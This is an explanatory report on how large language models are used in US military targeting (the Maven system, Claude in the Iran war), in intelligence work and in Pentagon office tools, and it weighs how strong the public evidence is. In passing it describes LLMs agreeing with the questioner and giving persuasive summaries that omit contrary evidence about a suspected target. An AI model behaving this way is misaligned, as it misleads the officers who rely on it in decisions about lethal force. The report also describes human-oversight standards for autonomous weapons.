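# Military, surveillance and police uses of large language models, and whether they arrive before broad social benefits

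## What language models do in military, intelligence and police work

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Analysts now use LLMs to search and summarise intelligence, military staffs use them to help propose and rank targets, and police officers use them to draft reports. Security agencies can also use them to screen people's communications.

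Many people worry that military, surveillance and police uses of LLMs will take hold before the technology brings broad social benefits, and before anyone has built adequate safeguards (the timing concern). In *AI on the battlefield*, Desmarais quotes one version of this concern from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group. Khlaaf found the sudden military deployment surprising because the wider research community does not think the tools are ready.

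### How an agency puts a language model to work

An LLM on its own is of limited use to an intelligence analyst because it composes text from patterns in its training data, which will not include last night's intercepted messages or the position of a friendly unit. Agencies therefore connect the model to their own documents and databases. When a user types a question, software searches these sources and passes the most relevant extracts to the model along with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Engineers can also give the model tools, such as a database query or a mapping program, for tasks that require them. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task over many such steps with limited human direction.

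A language model can process secret files without being trained on them. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) described a system based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that Microsoft had placed on an isolated government cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model was static, so users' text and uploads did not change it. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive who spoke for the project, said the aim was to stop the model from learning from users' questions and later revealing their contents.

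The Maven Smart System, the main intelligence and targeting platform of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War), works in a similar way. Palantir, a data-analytics company, builds the platform and connects LLMs to it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, which had access to unpublished Palantir documentation, describes three of the tools. One analyses documents that users upload, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and software, and a third lets staff build LLM functions without writing code.

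The LLM in a platform like this can be separated from the rest of the system. In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel said that the corps would not use Claude, Anthropic's LLM, within Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Replacing a model on classified networks is still slow. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that the department had relied on one AI vendor and could not easily switch others on.

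Connecting a model to good documents reduces its errors but does not remove them. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), such models generate false or misleading analysis that sounds persuasive, which makes a commander under pressure more likely to accept it.

### Language models and computer vision

Computer-vision models find and label objects in images or video, and armed forces adopted them years before LLMs. Developers often train a vision model on specialised data for a single job, whereas they train an LLM on a broad mix of web pages, books and computer code. In Maven, a vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target in a live drone or satellite feed, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

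Vision models and LLMs fail in different ways. A vision model may miss a tank or mistake a truck for one, while an LLM may mistranslate a message or support a conclusion with a fact that isn't in any document. According to the Brennan Center, Maven's vision algorithms in 2024 reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those figures are two years old and don't indicate how accurate an LLM is.

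Public debate often confuses the work of language models with that of computer vision. US forces used Maven's computer vision to find targets around the Red Sea in 2024, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) concludes that Maven was also more important than Claude to American targeting in the US war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Much commentary took Claude for the main driver, which the report treats as a mistake with some basis in fact, since Claude did work inside Maven.

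The confusion was greatest over a US strike that hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A speaker on the American radio programme Science Friday mentioned speculation that Claude had misidentified the building, and Karen Hao replied that it was unclear whether AI was to blame at all. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who pointed to human error. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary military assessment that blamed outdated maps and too little human supervision of an "AI-generated target list". That phrase could refer to several kinds of software, and none of these accounts establishes that an LLM misread anything.

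Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said that LLMs can take in thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns across time. The vision model turns pixels into labels, and the LLM processes those labels as text. The commentator benvanroo points out in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven already had older text models before it added LLMs. Those models extracted entities, such as names and places, from documents.

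### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle, which the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides into five steps. Officers plan what they need to find out. They collect information, openly from foreign newspapers and broadcasts or secretly with listening devices and satellites. They turn this information into reports, for instance by translating a document or describing a satellite photograph. Analysts then work out how the information fits together, what is likely to happen next and how it affects US interests. Finally, the service delivers a written analysis to a policymaker, whose further questions start the cycle again.

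Every step of the intelligence cycle involves language, but the last three involve the most. An LLM can translate and summarise during processing, compare reports during analysis, and draft the finished product. It can also help decide who may read that product. For example, CSIS describes a Maven feature for sharing intelligence with allies that includes an LLM-based library of disclosure policy.

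Agencies are drawn to language models because they expect to save time on assembling data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools his colleagues spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it, though this is a rough recollection and not a measurement. Errors made at this stage would also pass through the most later stages. A mistranslation reaches the analyst as an ordinary line in a report, and the policymaker may never see the original.

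Police investigations follow a less formal version of the same path, from statements, recordings and messages to a case file and a written report.

### The targeting cycle

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, in which the target appears too late to be included.

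In deliberate targeting, staff start from the commander's objectives and study possible targets as parts of a larger system, such as an air-defence network. Intelligence agencies vet the information behind each target. Staff then validate the target, including by checking whether an attack would comply with the law of war. They keep separate lists of restricted targets and of sites that forces must not strike. They also compare how well the available weapons and other means would achieve the effect they want. Orders for detailed planning, the strike and the assessment afterwards go out only after the joint force commander approves the ranked list of targets in whole or in part.

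Dynamic targeting compresses the same work into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The doctrine does not specify which tasks involve language, but readers can infer them from the material that staff handle at each step.

| Step | What people do | Language work |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect a possible target with sensors, following the commander's priorities | Some: intercepted messages and written reports, alongside much imagery |
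| Fix | Confirm what the target is and exactly where | Some: comparing sensor data with earlier reports |
| Track | Keep sensors on the target | Little |
| Target | Choose a weapon, check legal and other restrictions, obtain approval | Heavy: rules of engagement, no-strike lists, written options |
| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile and order the attack | Some: the order itself |
| Assess | Compare the result with the intended effect and recommend any further attack | Heavy: damage reports and recommendations |

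The "target" step can be the longest of the six, according to the U.S. Air Force, because staff must satisfy so many requirements before anyone may fire. Software that reads rules, lists and reports quickly could therefore bring some of its largest time savings in the step that includes the legal checks and approval. It could also save time in the assessment step. Klare writes that Maven with Claude could review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes.

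This public doctrine may no longer fully match current practice. The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released the text, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a SoftwareSeni company blog post based on Bloomberg reporting.

### Who decides, and who is watched

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends options to the person making a decision. A draft House defence bill would use a broader test, covering AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Senior US officials call Maven a decision-support system. Human review is a person's check of an AI output before anyone acts on it. The term covers both reopening the underlying intelligence and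 glancing at a screen and clicking.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. A weapon with a human "in the loop" engages only targets that an operator has selected. When the human is "on the loop", the operator monitors the weapon and can halt an attack. A fully autonomous weapon has the human "out of the loop". Once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack.

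US policy does not prohibit this last arrangement, although many news reports say it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a person can meet that standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* say that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers, which is more than the directive requires.

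The terms are also unsettled. "Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Mass domestic surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a country's own population at large, without individual suspicion. It doesn't require wiretaps. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei, 2026). Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture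 of any person's life, and can do this for millions of people. Foreign intelligence falls outside the definition, although the same software can be used for both.

### From Project Maven to classified networks

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision, because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has remained the main industry partner.

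LLMs came later. Al-Monitor (2026) recounts that ChatGPT's appearance in late 2022 opened Maven to many more people, since they could now ask it questions in ordinary language. The CIA launched a ChatGPT-like service for unclassified work in 2023. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 system went live in May 2024 on a network for top-secret information, though the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it.

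On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside a Palantir environment accredited for information up to the secret level. The companies said Claude could process large volumes of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted the advantage held by firms already skilled at government contracting, which helps explain why a young AI company entered through Palantir.

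Amodei later described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most capable models) to deploy on classified US networks. Microsoft's earlier system complicates that claim but does not clearly contradict it, because Microsoft was hosting an OpenAI model and the service was still awaiting accreditation. Anthropic also kept limits on the military's use of Claude, which were openly disputed in 2026.

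### Grades of evidence

Much of what these systems do is secret, so some public claims about them are much better supported than others. The most reliable source is the official record, which consists of directives, doctrine, budgets, contracts, court filings and statements by named officials. But it is often vague about the most important details. For example, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said on video in March 2026 that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. His statement confirms that they used AI, but doesn't identify the models or explain what each one contributed.

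Press reports are weaker evidence than the record, and their reliability depends partly on the source. The Marine colonel who ruled out Claude gave his name and spoke about a decision within his own service. An official at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery spoke anonymously when claiming that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure from a book by Katrina Manson but doesn't explain how it was measured. Anonymous sources are sometimes the only ones available on classified work, but their figures are better read as insiders' estimates.

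Vendor demonstrations and announcements show what a company wants to sell. In 2023 Palantir released a video of an analyst asking an AI assistant about battlefield conditions and receiving proposed courses of action. The scenario was illustrative, and the capabilities were still being planned. Palantir's 2024 announcement with Anthropic supported the case for military use by citing an insurer that had cut a two-week underwriting process to three hours, but that example doesn't show how well the models do military work.

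Forecasts are the weakest grade of evidence. In 2025 the director of the same imagery agency said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence. Such a statement is good evidence of what an agency intends, but it remains a forecast after the date has passed unless someone documents that the predicted event happened.

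## How language models are used to find and strike targets

The Maven Smart System is the clearest public example of language models in targeting. All US combatant commands, which direct American operations by region or function, now have it, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) quotes a Pentagon official, James Mazol, as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Those totals don't show how many users work on strikes or use the LLM tools. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network.

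Much of what Maven does in a strike doesn't require a language model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists three core functions: generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. The parts of the software that combine data and assess damage predate LLMs.

### From data feed to damage assessment

Targeting begins with data feeds. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many sensors produce data in incompatible formats, so analysts used to consult separate systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Maven shows the feeds on a single map, which ordinary data-integration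 software can do without an LLM.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery and mark possible targets, which analysts confirm or reject. This step doesn't involve an LLM either. The vision models need suitable training images. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an American targeting cell in Europe found that its algorithms were poorly adapted to snow and tanks. The staff gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, as Bateman and Manson recount.

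Staff must still confirm and vet a labelled object before anyone may attack it. Much of the evidence they check is written, so an LLM can help by searching reports, comparing them with the detection and summarising the result. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, describes AI as speeding up the "find and fix" part of the targeting cycle, which comes before anyone authorises a strike.

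Maven next proposes ways to attack the target. A recommendation algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other forces, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS doesn't describe this algorithm as an LLM, and conventional software can make these comparisons. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises reporting by the Guardian and the Washington Post. It adds that the software takes into account which weapons are in stock and how well they have worked on comparable targets. The software also applies "automated reasoning" to the question of whether a strike would be legal. An LLM could plausibly do the legal evaluation, but The Decoder doesn't identify which component does it.

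A person then orders the strike, which they can do from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. After the strike, the user watches the effects through live sensor feeds. This doesn't require an LLM, but one can help by summarising written damage reports.

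### What the language model adds

According to CSIS, LLMs appear to add two main capabilities to Maven. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, and the model can find patterns across thousands of detections. In such a system, each detection can reach the LLM as a line of text giving an object type, a position and a time. An analyst might ask which vehicles had returned to the same warehouse on three successive nights. The LLM would turn the question into a database search and summarise the matching records. It could make an error in writing the search or in describing the results.

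Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief who described this pattern-finding, also said LLMs can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. These tasks are harder to check than a database search because no record contains the right answer.

Palantir's 2023 demonstration video shows how the company imagined such an exchange. In VICE's description, a military operator responsible for eastern Europe receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces. The operator asks a chatbot for details and has it guess which enemy units are present, then uses it to order drone reconnaissance, generate several plans of attack and organise jamming of enemy communications. CSIS considers the video consistent with what Batir later described.

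By March 2026 Palantir was publishing examples that connected LLMs to outside sensors and software. In one, Maven took in detections from an external AI system, and users could ask AI agents about the detections in ordinary language. In another, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps. These examples are the company's own account of what the product can do, and they don't show that a military unit has used it that way in combat.

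Military staff can build their own LLM functions and assistants in Maven, so there may be no fixed list of the jobs LLMs do there. A unit could add a model to another part of its work without announcing it publicly.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, on January 3, 2026. CSIS gives the date as February, probably because press reports about Claude's role appeared that month. According to reporting cited by CSIS, the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system. Defense One cites reports that Pentagon leaders used Anthropic's tools to plan the mission. The exact functions Claude performed remain undisclosed, and planning could mean anything from summarising documents to comparing routes into Caracas.

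The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that in the war in Iran the Maven system, which had Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Fortune (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had confirmed that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was key to its preparations for the attack.

Defense One describes a smaller role for Claude. Relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it concludes that Claude helped coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models but didn't recommend targets directly. In this view, Claude was an add-on, like a sophisticated interface that simplified the operator's work. Manson similarly told Bateman that LLMs were speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision.

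These accounts may be compatible, because the Post was describing the output of Maven as a whole. A target list written by Claude could combine detections from a vision model, coordinates from a database and a ranking from another algorithm, in which case Claude would not have found the targets. Even so, calling Claude an interface may understate its influence. An LLM summarising several thousand detections has to leave most of them out, and its selection can affect which targets an officer considers.

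### The models that replaced Claude

Hours before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic's products in government systems after a dispute over contract terms. It gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Maven had relied on Claude for its LLM functions up to the announcement, and US forces continued to use Claude during the war.

The Pentagon took months to replace Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael as saying in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". By then, about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work with Anthropic models had moved. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. The Pentagon had stopped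 using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a longer list of replacements that month, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). He said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people who build each application choose its model. Sankar's list covers the Pentagon generally, whereas Michael specifically described people using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven.

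Sankar also said that the change had no operational impact. Neither official offered measurements, and both have an interest in presenting the change as easy, since the Pentagon is fighting Anthropic in court and Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. One developer's objections didn't keep LLMs out of military targeting software, because competitors were willing to supply them. Evidence about Claude's reliability in Maven may not apply to the models that replaced it.

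### How much faster targeting has become

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is within the range of 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor, citing CSIS, gives for the campaign after its first three weeks.

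These figures count strikes and don't measure what any piece of software contributed. Staff can identify a target well before the day they attack it. The planning process that Defense One describes includes a database of thousands of possible targets, which Maven can help to identify before a war begins. The White House's breakdown, reported by Klare, includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, many of which were presumably factories that analysts could have located long before the strikes.

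The best-known estimate of what LLMs add comes from the anonymous imagery official, who told Manson that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media reports a similar claim from Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 afterwards. Both versions come through Manson and give the same ratio, so they may well rest on a single estimate, and the second only weakly confirms the first.

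The record of strikes in Iran provides little support for the fivefold claim. If Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day without LLMs, it could have handled roughly the number struck on the first day, and about three times the later daily average, without them. The supply of aircraft and munitions may have limited the campaign more than staff work did. Maven could still have processed 5,000 targets on some days, since staff examine many targets that they never attack, but the number of strikes can't establish this.

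CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, held before Claude was available on the platform. In a widely repeated comparison, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of an American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many analysts regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

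The exercises took place in 2023 and 2024, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that Claude was available on classified networks. The saving in staff therefore can't be due to Claude, and is better evidence for the value of data integration and computer vision. Communications and sensors had also changed in the two decades since the Iraq war began. The result also comes from an exercise, in which targeting mistakes don't kill anyone.

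In October 2026, according to Stan, Sankar made the much larger claim that one person using AI can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. That is about 14 seconds per strike, which is too short for anyone to review the intelligence behind a target. Either other people do the reviewing before or afterwards, and the figure leaves out much of the labour, or the saving comes partly from doing less checking. Sankar denied that AI picks the targets and described targeting as a process, but gave no breakdown of the four hours.

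### Whether faster targeting can be as careful

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can assign tasks through the platform and validate the labels that AI systems produce. Automation could even give analysts more time for judgment, since they used to spend so much time gathering data. A single map may also prevent mistakes people make when copying information between systems.

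Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute considers LLMs too unreliable for this work. Manson describes how LLMs invent facts, reproduce biases and tend to agree with the person asking the question. The tendency to agree could be especially dangerous in targeting. An officer who suspects that a building is a command post may ask for evidence that it is one and receive a persuasive summary that leaves out contrary evidence.

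CSIS and Khlaaf are partly judging different things. The safeguard CSIS describes works best for computer vision, because an analyst can look at the image inside the yellow box and reject a bad label. Checking an LLM's summary of 200 reports is much harder. The analyst can follow the references to a few reports and confirm that the summary describes them correctly, but finding out whether it omitted something important may require reading the rest. That would use up much of the time the model saved.

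Developers can reduce errors by having a model check its answer before the user sees it. Manson mentions this option, but considers it a key question how far the military has built in such checks. A second pass by an LLM may also repeat the first one's mistake. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, expects AI to let US forces prepare targeting packages at "machine speed". But he insists that people must check the output of generative AI when lives are at stake, The Decoder reports.

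Deciding between CSIS and Khlaaf would require error rates for Maven's LLM functions and for staff doing the same work without them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Al-Monitor. Klare reports that critics blame overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in that war, but this criticism concerns the whole system, not specifically its LLMs. The public evidence gives CSIS good grounds for saying that Maven makes targeting faster, but much weaker grounds for saying that targeting remains rigorous, particularly in the steps that involve a language model.

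### Spoken orders for drone swarms

In Maven, LLMs mostly help people read information and prepare decisions. The Pentagon also wants commanders to be able to direct groups of drones in ordinary language. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for such software.

A commander might tell a swarm of drones to search a stretch of coast, stay north of a certain line and report any ships. Speech-recognition software would turn the order into text, and an LLM would convert the text into structured instructions that specify an area, a boundary and a task. Other software would then divide the work among the drones and steer them. If the LLM got the boundary wrong, the drones could act on the error before anyone noticed, so a cautious design would show the commander the instructions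 on a map and wait for approval.

A drone swarm that takes spoken orders through an LLM meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon if its commander can order it to destroy any warship in an area and the drones select the ships themselves. If a person approves each attack, the swarm doesn't meet the definition, and the LLM is only a way of issuing commands.

Getting drones to recognise their targets has proved difficult. Manson describes two American projects, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and a programme called Whiplash that turns jet skis into weapons. Developers adapted Maven's vision algorithms to run on drones and supplied them with a lot of data on Chinese vessels. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and the Pentagon showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025. But Bateman and Manson say target recognition on these drones has not been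 successful overall. The algorithms were hard to fit to many kinds of drone and arrived late, and some companies preferred to use their own.

Some people involved in this work argue that less accurate recognition would be acceptable in a war at sea, because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared combat area and almost anything left there would be hostile. Manson adds that US forces would still have to make sure the drones didn't attack their own ships. The argument is much weaker on land, especially in a city.

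Computing power may be another constraint. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and a distant data centre, so an LLM that controls a swarm may have to run on hardware close to the fighting. Harper reports that in September 2026 Mazol called secure computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, and said the Pentagon was considering how to supply troops in the field with computers in containers.

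As of late 2026, LLM control of drone swarms is still best classed as an expected use. The prize contest is good evidence that the Pentagon wants it, but not that it works in combat. LLMs can already turn a clear sentence into structured commands, so drones may be able to accept spoken orders well before they can reliably identify what they are attacking.

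## Intelligence analysis, planning and office work in armed forces

Most people in the US military who use a language model at work appear to use it for paperwork. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal, had 1.7 million users by September 2026, about 17 times as many as Maven had, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. User counts understate Maven's importance, because targeting mistakes can kill people. But they suggest that the typical military LLM user's work has much less to do with strikes than coverage of the Iran war implies.

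### What GenAI.mil offers

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. In August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). It had also planned to offer Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic interrupted that plan. One defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT was better for working with text (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

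GenAI.mil users can chat with a model, get answers from files they upload, search the web and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is also adding the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents. An employee could then ask which rule covers a travel claim and get an answer based on the policy.

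Much of the work is routine. Google Cloud mentions summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent about filling out travel forms. Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael gave a more ambitious example in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), saying that an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time could take five. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), another official, Jacob Glassman, recalled that an understaffed team used GenAI.mil to write such a report and called it their best in five years.

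Glassman didn't identify the report, and the people who wrote it also judged its quality. He doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. The public evidence for the time savings is still anecdotal, though the savings may be real.

### How much people use it

Officials have given different figures for daily use. In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had ever tried GenAI.mil and that about half a million of them used it "pretty much every day".

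The number of prompts fits Mazol's estimate better. CDO Magazine reports that by late May, 1.3 million users had sent just over 57 million prompts, or about 44 each in more than five months. At one prompt a day each, they would have reached that total in about six weeks. Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), published two days after Mazol spoke, gives a weekly figure higher than his total for all users to date. The two officials may have counted different things.

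Pressure from superiors also accounts for some of this use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day", according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. One official told Vincent that staff may not submit any work they haven't run through AI at least once. High adoption is therefore weak evidence that the tools improve the work.

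### What GenAI.mil cannot yet do

GenAI.mil's models are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified information, but not classified information. The Pentagon runs LLMs on classified networks through separate systems, such as Maven. Mazol said the Pentagon intends to deploy the leading models across its secret and top-secret networks, and in its most restricted programmes.

The platform also connects to little of the software people work in. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API (a connection through which other programs can call the model), couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't allow the official to build agents. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that the model itself may matter less than which software an employer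 lets it connect to.

The complaint about agents seems to conflict with official figures. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, and CDAO later counted hundreds of thousands. The official who complained may have lacked access to a feature that others had. Many of the agents may also be little more than chat assistants with saved instructions and documents, which would be far less useful than software that can read an inbox and send replies.

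Computing power is another limit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September, "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to match the size of the model to the job, since running a large model to fill in a form wastes scarce hardware. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in its 2027 budget for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them.

### Planning

Military planning falls between office work and targeting. Anthropic lists operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, along with intelligence analysis, simulation and cyber operations. A planner might have a model summarise the weather forecast, the positions of friendly units and the fuel available, then compare several schedules for an operation.

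Michael described AI's role in strikes as this kind of planning. He said in June that specialists still develop target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then helps work out the best time to hit a target "that someone else has selected". This conflicts with press reports that Maven suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran, though Michael may have meant only the final, approved lists.

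Even on Michael's account, the software would influence who gets hurt. A factory may be full of workers at noon and nearly empty at midnight. If a model recommends striking at noon because more aircraft are available then, it affects the number of deaths even though it didn't choose the target.

### What the 2025 prototype contracts were to build

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had received its award in June. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", but the Pentagon didn't specify which missions these would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

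The $200 million was a ceiling, and the initial commitments were far smaller. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry for OpenAI's contract, was last updated in March 2026 and shows about $2 million committed and an end date extended to June 2027. HigherGov lists the same initial sum for Google. Later amendments may have added money, but the ceilings are a poor guide to how much work the companies did.

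A freedom-of-information lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

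OpenAI's public description of the award was milder than the Pentagon's. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times, the company mentioned health care for service members and their families, purchasing data and cyber defence. Those uses are plausible, but the Pentagon's notice of the award covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

The contracts required the companies to provide the Pentagon with expertise as well as software. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets and briefings on military operations. The companies would report on how their models performed, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. The contracts describe the purpose as "iterative refinement" of the models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. For example, the Pentagon might supply intelligence questions with known answers, and a company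 could test its model on them, adjust it and test it again.

Anthropic said it would develop working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning continues a model's training on specialised material, so unlike a document search, it changes the model itself. According to *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), Google's contribution included its AI chips, its cloud and Agentspace, a product for AI agents.

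Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the terms show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released pages document close collaboration, but they are weaker evidence about the products because the government redacted the descriptions of what it later added to the contracts.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to the risk forecasts because a company assessing the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest. The reason given in the contracts for this arrangement is that the labs know what is coming next. That is a good reason to consult them about future capabilities, but a poor one to rely on their judgment of whether a model is safe enough to use.

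According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for tools now running on classified networks. A February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that an earlier document called for "OpenAI Mission Models" that would rarely refuse a request, wording that OpenAI says it rejected. In May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, according to the German broadcaster DW.

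### An analyst with 400 foreign reports

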